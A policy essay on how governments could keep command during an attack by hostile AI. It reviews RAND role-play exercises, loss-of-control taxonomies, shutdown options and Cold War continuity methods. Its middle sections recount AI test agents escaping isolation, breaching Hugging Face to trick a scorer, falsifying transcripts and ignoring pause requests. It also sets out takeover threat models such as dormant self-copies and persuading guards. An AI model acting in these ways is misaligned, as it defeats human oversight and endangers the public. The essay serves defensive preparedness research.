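Work on responding to AI incidents has mostly concerned people who attack or misuse AI systems. In June 2024 CISA held its first exercise on the subject, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. The playbook that followed in January 2025 explains how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. In July 2025 the White House recommended that CISA add AI to its wider instructions for responding to cyber incidents. These measures would help with detection, but they don't establish who could order a company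 to shut down a model, or what officials should do if their response tools also depended on that model.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, considers three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing an advanced model, and AI helping someone make a biological weapon. It recommends that the federal government get better at detecting and responding to all three. A 2025 RAND Europe study focuses on loss of control and urges governments and companies to agree in advance on warning signs, when to escalate, and how to contain a system. Both studies argue from scenarios and do not measure how any government has actually performed.

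California has gone further than the federal government in one respect. Since January 2026, it has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. Developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule gives an emergency agency a formal role and will help it learn from early failures, but even 24 hours is a long time if an AI system is attacking the government's communications.

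US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme for advanced AI at the energy department. The programme would test for signs that a system could escape human control, and the results would inform recommendations for containment and contingency plans. This would partly address the lack of preparation before an incident, but the bill does not set out how a president or a successor would command the response. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

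## How would an attack by hostile AI differ from a nuclear strike?

No president has had to command a response to an attack by AI, so the closest thing to a test is a role-play. In 2025 RAND ran one called Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents attack machines around the world. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through its own actions, such as writing and running software, without a person approving each step. There is also some evidence from real events, because in 2026 agents broke into other organisations' computers.

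### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the scenario, held over two months starting in spring 2025 with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 members. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

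The crisis unfolded in two turns:

1. **The attack.** A huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide, but they can't tell who is responsible.
2. **One week later.** Investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

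In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

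A government can't make all of these responses at once. Sending forces towards Taiwan would give Beijing good reason to treat an American request to shut down Chinese networks as a trick. Telling Beijing which American systems were failing would be reckless if China had caused the failures. The responses to terrorists and to AI have more in common, since both need China's help, but a coalition against terrorists can take months to build, while hostile AI software may spread in hours. If officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that China is responsible and act on that, there is a 40 per cent chance that they are threatening a country whose help they may need.

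The players were also reluctant to wait for proof because they feared more attacks, and that fear pushed them towards more aggressive action. They therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

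Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might have infected, but they thought the government had little ability to do so, and they didn't know which machines were most at risk. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

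All four groups wanted a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, and they wanted it set up before any crisis. Chinese officials have at least considered the subject. China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

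Players in only one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need channels it could trust. (Elsewhere, Smith and colleagues write more loosely that many participants saw a need for secure communications.) Yet every group's plan for the second turn required large-scale coordination between the government and companies, allies and civil society. A back channel to Beijing would have the same weakness unless the two sides had agreed how to detect a forged message.

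### What the role-play can and cannot show

An exercise like this is good at finding missing plans. When four groups look for a way to shut down infected machines and can't find one, the gap is probably real. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND's researchers wrote the attack into the scenario and deliberately emphasised loss of control. It also can't show whether the players' ideas would work. In an essay on the exercises, Girven calls the field "still largely speculative".

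The sample was also small and unusual. RAND invited many of the players because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. One group had no current or former senior officials, and nine of its 12 members were junior analysts. The researchers changed the scenario slightly between runs, which may explain some of the differences between groups. Even without those changes, chance could explain why trusted communications came up only once. If half of all such groups would raise the issue, there would still be about a 31 per cent chance of it coming up in no more than one of four runs.

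The exercise's main limitation for continuity of government is that it tested only one of the six steps of command, deciding what to do. The players knew who was in charge and could talk freely, and an expert correctly told them that AI agents were responsible. A harder version would put the president out of contact, give two players conflicting reports, and add a forged order. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page reports that the centre has now run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, so it has had the chance to try variations.

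### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

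OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a detailed chronology, which shows how long it took people to understand what was happening:

- **12 May:** An agent leaves the first message for others.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices an agent using the messages and reaching the internet. The people who later lead the security response don't learn how much this matters.
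- **5 July:** After the agents' activity crashes an internal service, the security team starts closing the routes it knows about. Rebuilding the service also happens to erase the messages.
- **8 July:** The agents have set up a new message board by a different method.
- **11 July:** They break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the break-in.
- **19–21 July:** An alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It connects its agents to the break-in on 20 July and says so publicly the next day.

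OpenAI thought it had solved the problem in early July and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). People had noticed something in late May, but the information did not reach those with the authority to act on it, which was a failure at the first step of command.

Hugging Face knew that a system of AI agents had attacked it before it knew whose system it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to autonomous agents, but the company had not determined which model powered them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Knowing that AI agents were responsible would not have settled the argument among RAND's players, because China or a terrorist group could also use them.

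A government may learn of a breach long after it happens. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. Ministers could not have responded in the meantime, whether the company was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it.

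Neither incident was an attack on a government's ability to command. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get better test results, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The inquiry covered a single week and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. Still, the incident is good evidence that large numbers of agents can cooperate without permission and resume after an apparent fix.

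### Comparing the two kinds of attack

The table compares a nuclear missile strike with an attack on a government by hostile AI. Its last column separates what has happened from what people only expect.

| | Nuclear missile strike | Attack by hostile AI | Evidence for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Minutes, at most about half an hour | Perhaps months of unclear signs, then little or no warning of the damage itself | People missed early signs in 2026. The rest is conjecture |
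| Attribution | Usually quick for missiles launched from land | Days or longer | Good. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in |
| Visibility | Obvious once weapons explode | Possibly hidden until the AI acts | Good for hidden intrusions. Conjecture for an AI hiding inside a government |
| Duration | The worst destruction probably comes within hours or days | Weeks or longer, with repeated returns | One case of agents returning after a fix. A long campaign is conjecture |
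| Countries hit | Mainly those at war, though fallout and shortages spread | Possibly most connected countries at once | Agents have crossed borders. A simultaneous global attack is conjecture |
| Communications | Cut | Cut, monitored or falsified | Agents have falsified some records. Control of a government's channels is conjecture |

An officer who sees missiles on a screen knows what to decide but has almost no time to do it, whereas officials facing hostile AI might have plenty of time but be unsure what they need to decide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception by AI systems. Milder forms of such behaviour may appear long before anything dangerous happens, so a government that treated each one as an emergency would soon stop paying attention. Once AI agents act, though, they can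 act quickly. In July, hundreds of them were using a way into Hugging Face within hours of one agent discovering it.

Deterrence weakens when the victim cannot quickly identify the attacker. A state that fires missiles expects its victim to know where they came from and to fire back, although a missile from a submarine is harder to trace. A hostile AI has no capital city to threaten. President Carter's staff could plan for a successor who would negotiate with Moscow, but the agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario would not talk, so a president's successor might have to guess their goals from their actions.

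An AI attack could harm command most through communications, but this is also where there is the least evidence. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately falsified the record of their actions in more than 7 per cent of about 1,300 transcripts. The examples were crude tests that a reader would easily notice. The agents also tried to edit the transcripts afterwards, but the investigators did not see them succeed. These findings show that agents will sometimes falsify the records people use to supervise them, but not that they could deceive a cabinet. Human hackers such as Salt Typhoon, however, have already broken into the telephone networks that officials use.

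Unlike a nuclear warhead, a hostile AI could remain active while the government was trying to recover. Restoring a telephone exchange would be progress for a surviving minister after a missile strike, but after an AI attack it may give the attacker another way to listen. The two kinds of attack may differ less in duration than they seem to. Reagan's mobile teams prepared for a nuclear war lasting six months, and a city would take years to recover from a single warhead.

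If many countries were attacked at the same time, each would have fewer others to ask for help. Ukraine in 2022 relied on intelligence, satellite terminals and data storage from countries that were not under attack. In RAND's scenario, the AI agents have spread worldwide, so foreign suppliers would be dealing with their own emergencies. But governments that share an enemy have a reason to cooperate, which is why every group of players wanted to talk to Beijing.

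A nuclear strike would be far deadlier at the start. The attack in RAND's scenario kills 26 people in Los Angeles, whereas one warhead on that city could kill hundreds of thousands. The president and most of the successors would probably survive the first day of a cyberattack, so the law of succession would matter less. If the government failed, it would more likely be because its leaders didn't know what was happening, or because nobody could tell which of their orders were genuine.

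### Degrees of loss of control

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this definition because it limits the term to catastrophes. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, which covers any situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

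Their advice to agree in advance on warning signs, escalation and containment responds to a gap in each area:

- **Detection.** Experts don't agree on which abilities or warning signs to look for, and an AI model may behave differently in a test than it does in use.
- **Escalation.** No clear threshold exists for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Measures to contain an AI may fail if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

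Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, sorts incidents by how bad they are and how hard they are to stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is relatively easy to contain | A coding agent deletes a company's database after being told to change nothing |
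| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum, permanent harm | Human extinction |

To reach these categories, the Apollo researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that could count as loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. Of these, eight were Bounded and four were Strict. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The researchers don't estimate how likely any scenario is.

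Economic cost is a poor guide to the danger for a government. If an AI cut a president off from the armed forces for two hours, the direct cost might be small enough to count as a Deviation. But those two hours could be the most important of the war if an enemy attacked during them. Stix and colleagues accept that cost is an imperfect measure. They also used the same estimate for both severity and persistence, so a short, expensive disaster looks the same on their chart as a long one with the same total cost.

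By their standard, the break-in at Hugging Face was probably a Deviation, although OpenAI needed more than one attempt to stop it. The second turn of Robot Insurgency describes at least a Bounded loss of control, which would become Strict if the agents caused human extinction.

Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", because nobody may be able to identify when it happened. Nuclear war plans start from an event that someone can time to the minute. FEMA's passive triggers, which let staff activate a continuity plan on their own, also need a condition that people can recognise, and a gradual loss of control might never meet one.

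Gruetzemacher distinguishes an AI that intentionally undermines human control from an accidental loss of control, which might involve automated systems competing for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. For accidents, Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, because the trouble stops once the systems are separated. A hostile AI adapts, so the government needs a series of increasingly severe measures, each deliberately ordered by someone with the authority to do so. Such an attack would therefore create the greatest need for lawful command while perhaps disrupting the communications that command depends on.

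### Could a government manage such an attack?

Many of RAND's players doubted it. They thought an effective response in the second turn might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. One reason for pessimism is that an AI can copy itself. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI under attack might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and revive itself when the government relaxes its restrictions. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that they find them all, if each search is independent, is:

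0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

That is about one chance in 23,000, and on average ten copies would remain.

Strong countermeasures could also do great harm. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines steps as extreme as shutting down the internet worldwide. A president who ordered a shutdown might then be unable to send any other orders. Leaders who knew the harm it would do might also hesitate until the AI had spread too far for the shutdown to work.

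The Hugging Face case gives some grounds for optimism, because the company detected the intrusion within days and used AI to reconstruct it. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), safety rules against work on malicious software kept leading models from helping with parts of the analysis, so the company used another model, GLM. A government could avoid that delay by arranging access to suitable models in advance.

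The agents' own command was also poor. OpenAI says some agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. When one agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The agents did not consistently question goals from other agents, so they too had trouble telling which instructions to trust. Their activity had also crashed a service and drawn attention to itself. Any group large enough to attack a whole country may find it hard to stay hidden.

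A hostile AI needs computers, electricity and networks, which people can in principle take away. Computers can be rebuilt from clean backups, unlike a city after a nuclear strike. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy. But such arguments depend on how capable the AI is. RAND researchers have suggested that practical safeguards could protect infrastructure even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to that work, is less confident that the safeguards would hold, but points out that success would also protect against a state or company that used such a system to seize power.

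For agents like those of 2026, the optimists have the better evidence, because OpenAI stopped the activity and no lasting harm to the public has come to light. But OpenAI could lock away the main model involved because it held the model and had never released it, an advantage a government might lack. No single company could lock away a similar model that thousands of people had downloaded. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

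### How likely is it?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) expects AI to make hacking more strategically effective, mainly by relieving the shortage of human experts that has held attackers back. Sceptics can point out that states have had skilled hackers for decades and have rarely achieved much of strategic importance through hacking alone. Sulmeyer agrees that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of expectations. Russia's attack on Viasat, for instance, did not stop the Ukrainian army from fighting.

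A successful attack by a hostile AI would also need several things to go wrong. The AI would have to work against human control, be capable of attacking a government, escape detection while it prepared, and survive the response. If each had an independent chance of, say, 30 per cent, the chance of all four would be less than 1 per cent (0.3⁴). But independence is doubtful, because an AI capable enough to attack a government would probably also be better at hiding and surviving. One advance in ability could therefore raise three of the four chances together. There would also be many AI systems, each another opportunity for something to go wrong.

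Stix and colleagues observe that no real incident has reached the scale of the scenarios they studied. But they think society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely, because companies and governments will keep giving more capable systems more access to important work. This argument is theoretical and doesn't predict a date, so the risk in any particular year could still be low.

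A state using AI agents to attack another government seems more likely than an AI attacking on its own, because the state supplies the motive and can protect its agents from being shut down. On the first day, a president might be unable to tell which kind of attack it was. In RAND's scenario, finding out who was responsible took a week, and by then a government that had guessed wrong might already have been close to war with China.

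## Which Cold War methods would still work against hostile AI?

Cold War planners mostly prepared for an enemy who would destroy things. They expected to use any line that still worked after an attack, and if the capital went silent, they assumed it was gone. An attacker inside the government's networks can leave the lines working and silence the capital at any time without destroying it. Methods that rely on physical objects, or on people who know each other, still work fairly well against such an attacker. Predelegation works worst because it relies on silence as evidence that the capital is gone.

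### Shelter and dispersal

A bunker's thick walls would still help against armed drones controlled by a hostile AI, but much of what could disable a modern command post would arrive by cable or in somebody's bag. Stuxnet, malicious software that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, reached control computers that had no internet connection, probably on a memory stick. It also showed the operators normal readings while the machines were failing. Infected computers in a bunker could similarly show a leader false reports about the whole country.

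A bunker's protection against hostile AI depends on what people bring into it. Its power, air and water systems need manual controls. Its staff need computers rebuilt from clean copies, along with paper maps and lists. They also need a way to learn about the outside world without using the government's networks, even if that only means sending somebody out to look.

Planners who relied on dispersal assumed that the enemy couldn't find every group in time and that groups in different places would fail separately. Finding people has become easier. Israeli analysts could follow Khamenei's bodyguards through traffic cameras, and more capable software could follow many more people at once. Distance also gives less protection than it did, because teams in different states may share a software flaw. Each team therefore needs different equipment.

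### Successors and advance authority

A line of succession works best when everyone knows who has died. Hostile AI might leave every leader alive but cut off communication with some and imitate others. The list of successors would be hard to erase or alter, because it is in thousands of printed books and many officers know the top of it by heart, but reports of deaths are easier to fake. A convincing report that the president and vice-president were dead could lead the speaker to take the oath in good faith, and the country would then have two people acting as president.

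One remedy is to require a witness, someone who has seen the body or was present at the attack, before a successor takes over. This could delay the succession by hours if the president really is dead, so the successor might need limited defensive powers in the meantime. Congress would also have to decide what happens when a senior official is alive but out of contact, which the 1947 act leaves unclear.

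Predelegation has the most serious problem. Eisenhower's commanders, British submarine captains and the officers at Perimeter's reserve post were supposed to treat loss of contact as part of the evidence that they should act on their own. An attacker inside the networks could both cut them off and fake signs of an attack. Short-lived authority to take reversible protective steps is still useful, but authority to use force is much more dangerous if what appears on a screen can satisfy its conditions.

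### Radios, couriers and sealed codes

Cold War planners expected an enemy to cut or jam their radio links, though they also guarded against false messages. HF radio still bypasses telephone companies and the internet. But many modern sets are computers, and an attacker who controls any suitable transmitter can join a conversation and imitate a governor's voice. The government would need some simple sets with no software that outsiders can change, operators who practise with them, and codes to prove who is speaking.

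Slow communication channels become more useful when an attack lasts for weeks. Couriers driving in shifts could take a sealed order from Washington to Denver in about 30 hours. That would be too slow for a missile attack, but fast enough to tell a governor which networks are safe to reconnect.

Of the Cold War methods, sealed codes have lost the least effectiveness. Even an AI that had read every government email would not have the code printed inside an unopened plastic case, as long as no connected computer had ever held that code. The government therefore has to generate and print its codes on isolated machines and deliver them by hand. The main remaining risk is that someone deceives, bribes or threatens the person who holds the case.

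### The Washington-Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Written messages gave each side time to translate carefully and think before replying.

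The cable for the Washington–Moscow hotline ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side encrypted its messages with random tapes that it delivered through its embassy and used only once, so neither had to reveal its more secret equipment. The cable was less secure than the encryption. A bulldozer cut it in Denmark, and a farmer ploughed through it in Finland. The two governments later added satellite links.

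The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first major test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the hotline to explain that US aircraft were flying to its aid. That removed one possible cause of a mistaken Soviet response. Two days later the Soviet premier used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting, so it could clarify hostile intentions too.

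The hotline depended on each leader controlling the forces the other was worried about. A president who calls Moscow about a missile is talking to someone who can explain the launch and perhaps order a halt to others. Neither leader could explain a rogue AI's actions or order it to stop.

### A line to Beijing

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up their own channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House wrote "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing wrote "AI incidents". The quoted sentences about the channel don't give an opening date or define an incident.

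Political support may be thin. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said it must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

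A channel would be most useful if an AI attacked both countries and each suspected the other, as many of the players in RAND's exercise feared. But a Chinese denial would mean little by itself, because a guilty government would probably deny it too. Suppose American officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that China is responsible. An innocent China would certainly send a denial, and a guilty one would do so nine times in ten. After receiving it, the officials should still put the chance of guilt at about 57 per cent:

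(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.57

Now suppose Beijing also sends records from its own damaged systems. China would always send these if it were innocent, and would fake them one time in five if it were guilty. The chance of guilt then falls to about 23 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the two governments should agree in advance what evidence they would exchange. That will be difficult because the records would reveal each country's weaknesses to its main rival. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles, though experts also saw room for cooperation on shared cybersecurity weaknesses.

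Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008. But China suspended several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. During an AI attack, officials in Washington wouldn't know whether Chinese officials were refusing to answer or the AI had cut the line.

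Regular use of a hotline would make a fault easier to recognise. American and Soviet operators tested theirs every hour, so they usually found a break long before anyone needed the line. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. A line to Beijing could also use random keys delivered by courier, as the Soviet hotline did. It would be worth building even if it did nothing to stop the AI, because it would cost little and might prevent a mistaken war.

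| Method | What it assumed | Does this hold against an attacker inside the networks? | What would need to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Danger stays outside the walls | Partly. Malicious software and false reports can get in | Manual controls, clean computers and an independent view of the outside |
| Dispersal | The enemy can't find every group, and groups fail separately | Partly. Tracking is easier, and distant groups may share software | Different equipment for each group |
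| Named successors | People know who is dead | The list holds up well, but reports of deaths may be false | Witnesses, and rules for leaders who are out of contact |
| Predelegation | Silence is evidence that leaders are gone | No. The attacker can create the silence | Short-lived authority for steps that people can undo |
| Non-digital links | The enemy will mainly cut or jam them | Mostly, if the equipment is simple | Trained operators, and codes to expose impostors |
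| Physical authentication | Nobody can copy a sealed code without handling it | Yes, if no connected computer has held the code | Isolated printing, delivery by hand and several holders |
| Direct lines between rivals | Each leader controls the forces that worry the other | No, but a line could still prevent a mistaken war | Agreed evidence, frequent tests and keys delivered by hand |

### The shutdown problem

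If a government can't find a hostile AI and remove it, it may have to cut off the computers, networks or electricity that the AI depends on. Its own orders travel over many of the same networks and need the same electricity. Gruetzemacher groups the possible measures into three classes:

- **Class 0** affects at most a single data centre. It includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems.
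- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, for example by closing groups of data centres, cutting networks or disabling robots.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power and factories. It would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so it is only for preventing something even worse.

As a rough rule, Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a class when the damage from the AI is about as great as the stronger measures would cause. Class 2 needs the highest political authority and very strong evidence, but by the time the evidence is that strong, the AI may already have damaged the links that leaders need to give the order.

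The widespread blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a mild example of what would follow a deliberate shutdown. Mobile phone service faded over several hours as backup batteries ran out, and people followed the news on car and battery-powered radios. Most had electricity again by the next morning. After a deliberate shutdown, officials couldn't safely turn everything back on so soon, because dormant copies of the AI might restart. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it. Leaders might have to govern without normal networks for weeks, without knowing when they would return.

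Vermeer examined three drastic options that the United States might be able to use on its own, at short notice and across the world:

- **Shutting down the internet.** No single switch exists, and much of the network is outside American control. A capable AI might find ways to keep communicating after people had lost theirs. Even a successful shutdown would only contain it, and people would have to organise the rest of the work without the internet.
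- **Electromagnetic pulse.** By Vermeer's rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Other nuclear powers might think a war had started, and the damage could hurt people's ability to respond more than it hurt the AI.
- **Releasing another AI.** A "hunter/killer" AI could search for the hostile one and delete it. It could have whole data centres at its disposal while its target had to steal computing power. But it might need so much independence to win that people lost control of it as well.

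Vermeer considers specialised AI the most promising of the three, though still highly speculative, and concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable. The study left out smaller measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so this conclusion applies only to global action. Vermeer thinks countries could respond locally and regionally if they planned together beforehand.

Planning can also make the loss of communications less damaging. Before cutting a network, a government could send out instructions on which radio channel to use next, when to listen and who may order the network restored. If officials leave those decisions until afterwards, they may have no way to pass them on.

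Gruetzemacher also raises the possibility of an automatic shutdown if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. This would be a form of predelegation with the same weakness, because an attacker who wanted a blackout could cause one by cutting those people off. Gruetzemacher generally considers automatic triggers unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive.

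### Why leaders who can still govern might act sooner

A president who expects to lose control of the country after a shutdown has a strong reason to put it off. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise extreme measures if they know that the harm will be manageable and that government will continue. A simple calculation shows why. On average, a shutdown is worth its cost when:

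chance that the threat is real × chance that the shutdown works × harm prevented > harm caused by the shutdown

Suppose the AI would cause 100 units of harm and a shutdown has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. If the shutdown would cause 40 units of harm, partly because the government would stop functioning, the president should act only if the threat is at least 80 per cent likely to be real. If radios, food reserves and backup power reduce that harm to 10 units, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The president could then act much earlier, when the AI might still be easier to contain.

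Acting earlier also means more mistakes. If a government orders a shutdown whenever it judges a threat 20 per cent likely to be real, as many as four in five shutdowns could be false alarms. A president who wanted to silence opponents might also be more tempted to order a shutdown if the country could survive it. Better preparation therefore makes it more important to decide who must confirm the threat and how soon Congress or the courts can review the shutdown order.

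Gruetzemacher recommends starting with food, medicine and power supplies, and doubts that existing continuity plans are good enough. These preparations might even deter a hostile AI, by making it believable that people would shut down the infrastructure it depends on. Deterrence would work only on an AI that weighed its chances of success, and there is no direct evidence that it would. The preparations would still help after an ordinary blackout, so the case for them doesn't depend on deterrence.

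### Limits that bind any attacker

Some researchers think that humans could defend themselves even against a superintelligence. In the RAND working paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Edward Geist and Alvin Moon looked for fundamental limits on what such a system could do. Gruetzemacher concludes from this that defenders don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if their security rests on mathematical and physical limits. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, also consider limits on what a superintelligence could observe, compute and physically do.

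In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe two people, Alice and Bob, whose messages an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Their last defence is a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. The Washington-Moscow hotline used the same principle.

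A one-time pad can shift each letter of a message forward in the alphabet by a random amount, given by the matching letter of a key. The key XMCK turns HOLD into EANN, and the key ZSWJ turns FIRE into EANN. Every four-letter key is equally likely, so an attacker who sees only EANN learns nothing about which four-letter word was sent, however intelligent the attacker is.

Secrecy doesn't prevent forgery. If AIvan guesses that EANN means HOLD, it can replace EANN with CUTO, which Bob will decrypt as FIRE. Alice and Bob therefore also need a tag to authenticate the message. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have known how to design tags that limit any forger's chance of success to, say, one in a million, no matter how much computing power it has.

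These guarantees hold only if people follow the rules. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union printed some one-time pad pages twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read all or part of about 3,000 messages. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects a very capable AI to undermine the assumptions behind a limit, or the system that relies on it, rather than break the limit itself. For example, an AI might look for someone who prints the pads carelessly, or a camera that can see the key.

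Prediction also has limits. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that tiny uncertainties in a chaotic system can grow until nobody can predict what it will do. In pinball, for instance, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 hits, an error the size of an atom would exceed two centimetres (5¹² is about 244 million). A team that chose its next hiding place by rolling dice would be similarly hard to predict, but an attacker doesn't need to predict where the team will go if it can see the team arrive on camera. More broadly, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that such limits wouldn't stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity.

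### Deceiving the people in charge

An attacker who can't break a code can try to persuade someone who knows it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* says that human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards RAND recommends, often by manipulating people. It also mentions experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human guard into releasing it. He often succeeded, but he played only a few games and kept the conversations secret, so they are weak evidence of how trained officials would respond.

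Hospital experiments offer better evidence about obedience to orders given by telephone. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had a stranger posing as a doctor call 22 nurses and order an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug, against hospital rules. Twenty-one began to obey before an observer stopped them. In a 1977 study by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, the nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues, and only two of 18 were ready to give it. The studies differed in other ways, but together they suggest that knowledge and a chance to ask someone else can make people much harder to deceive.

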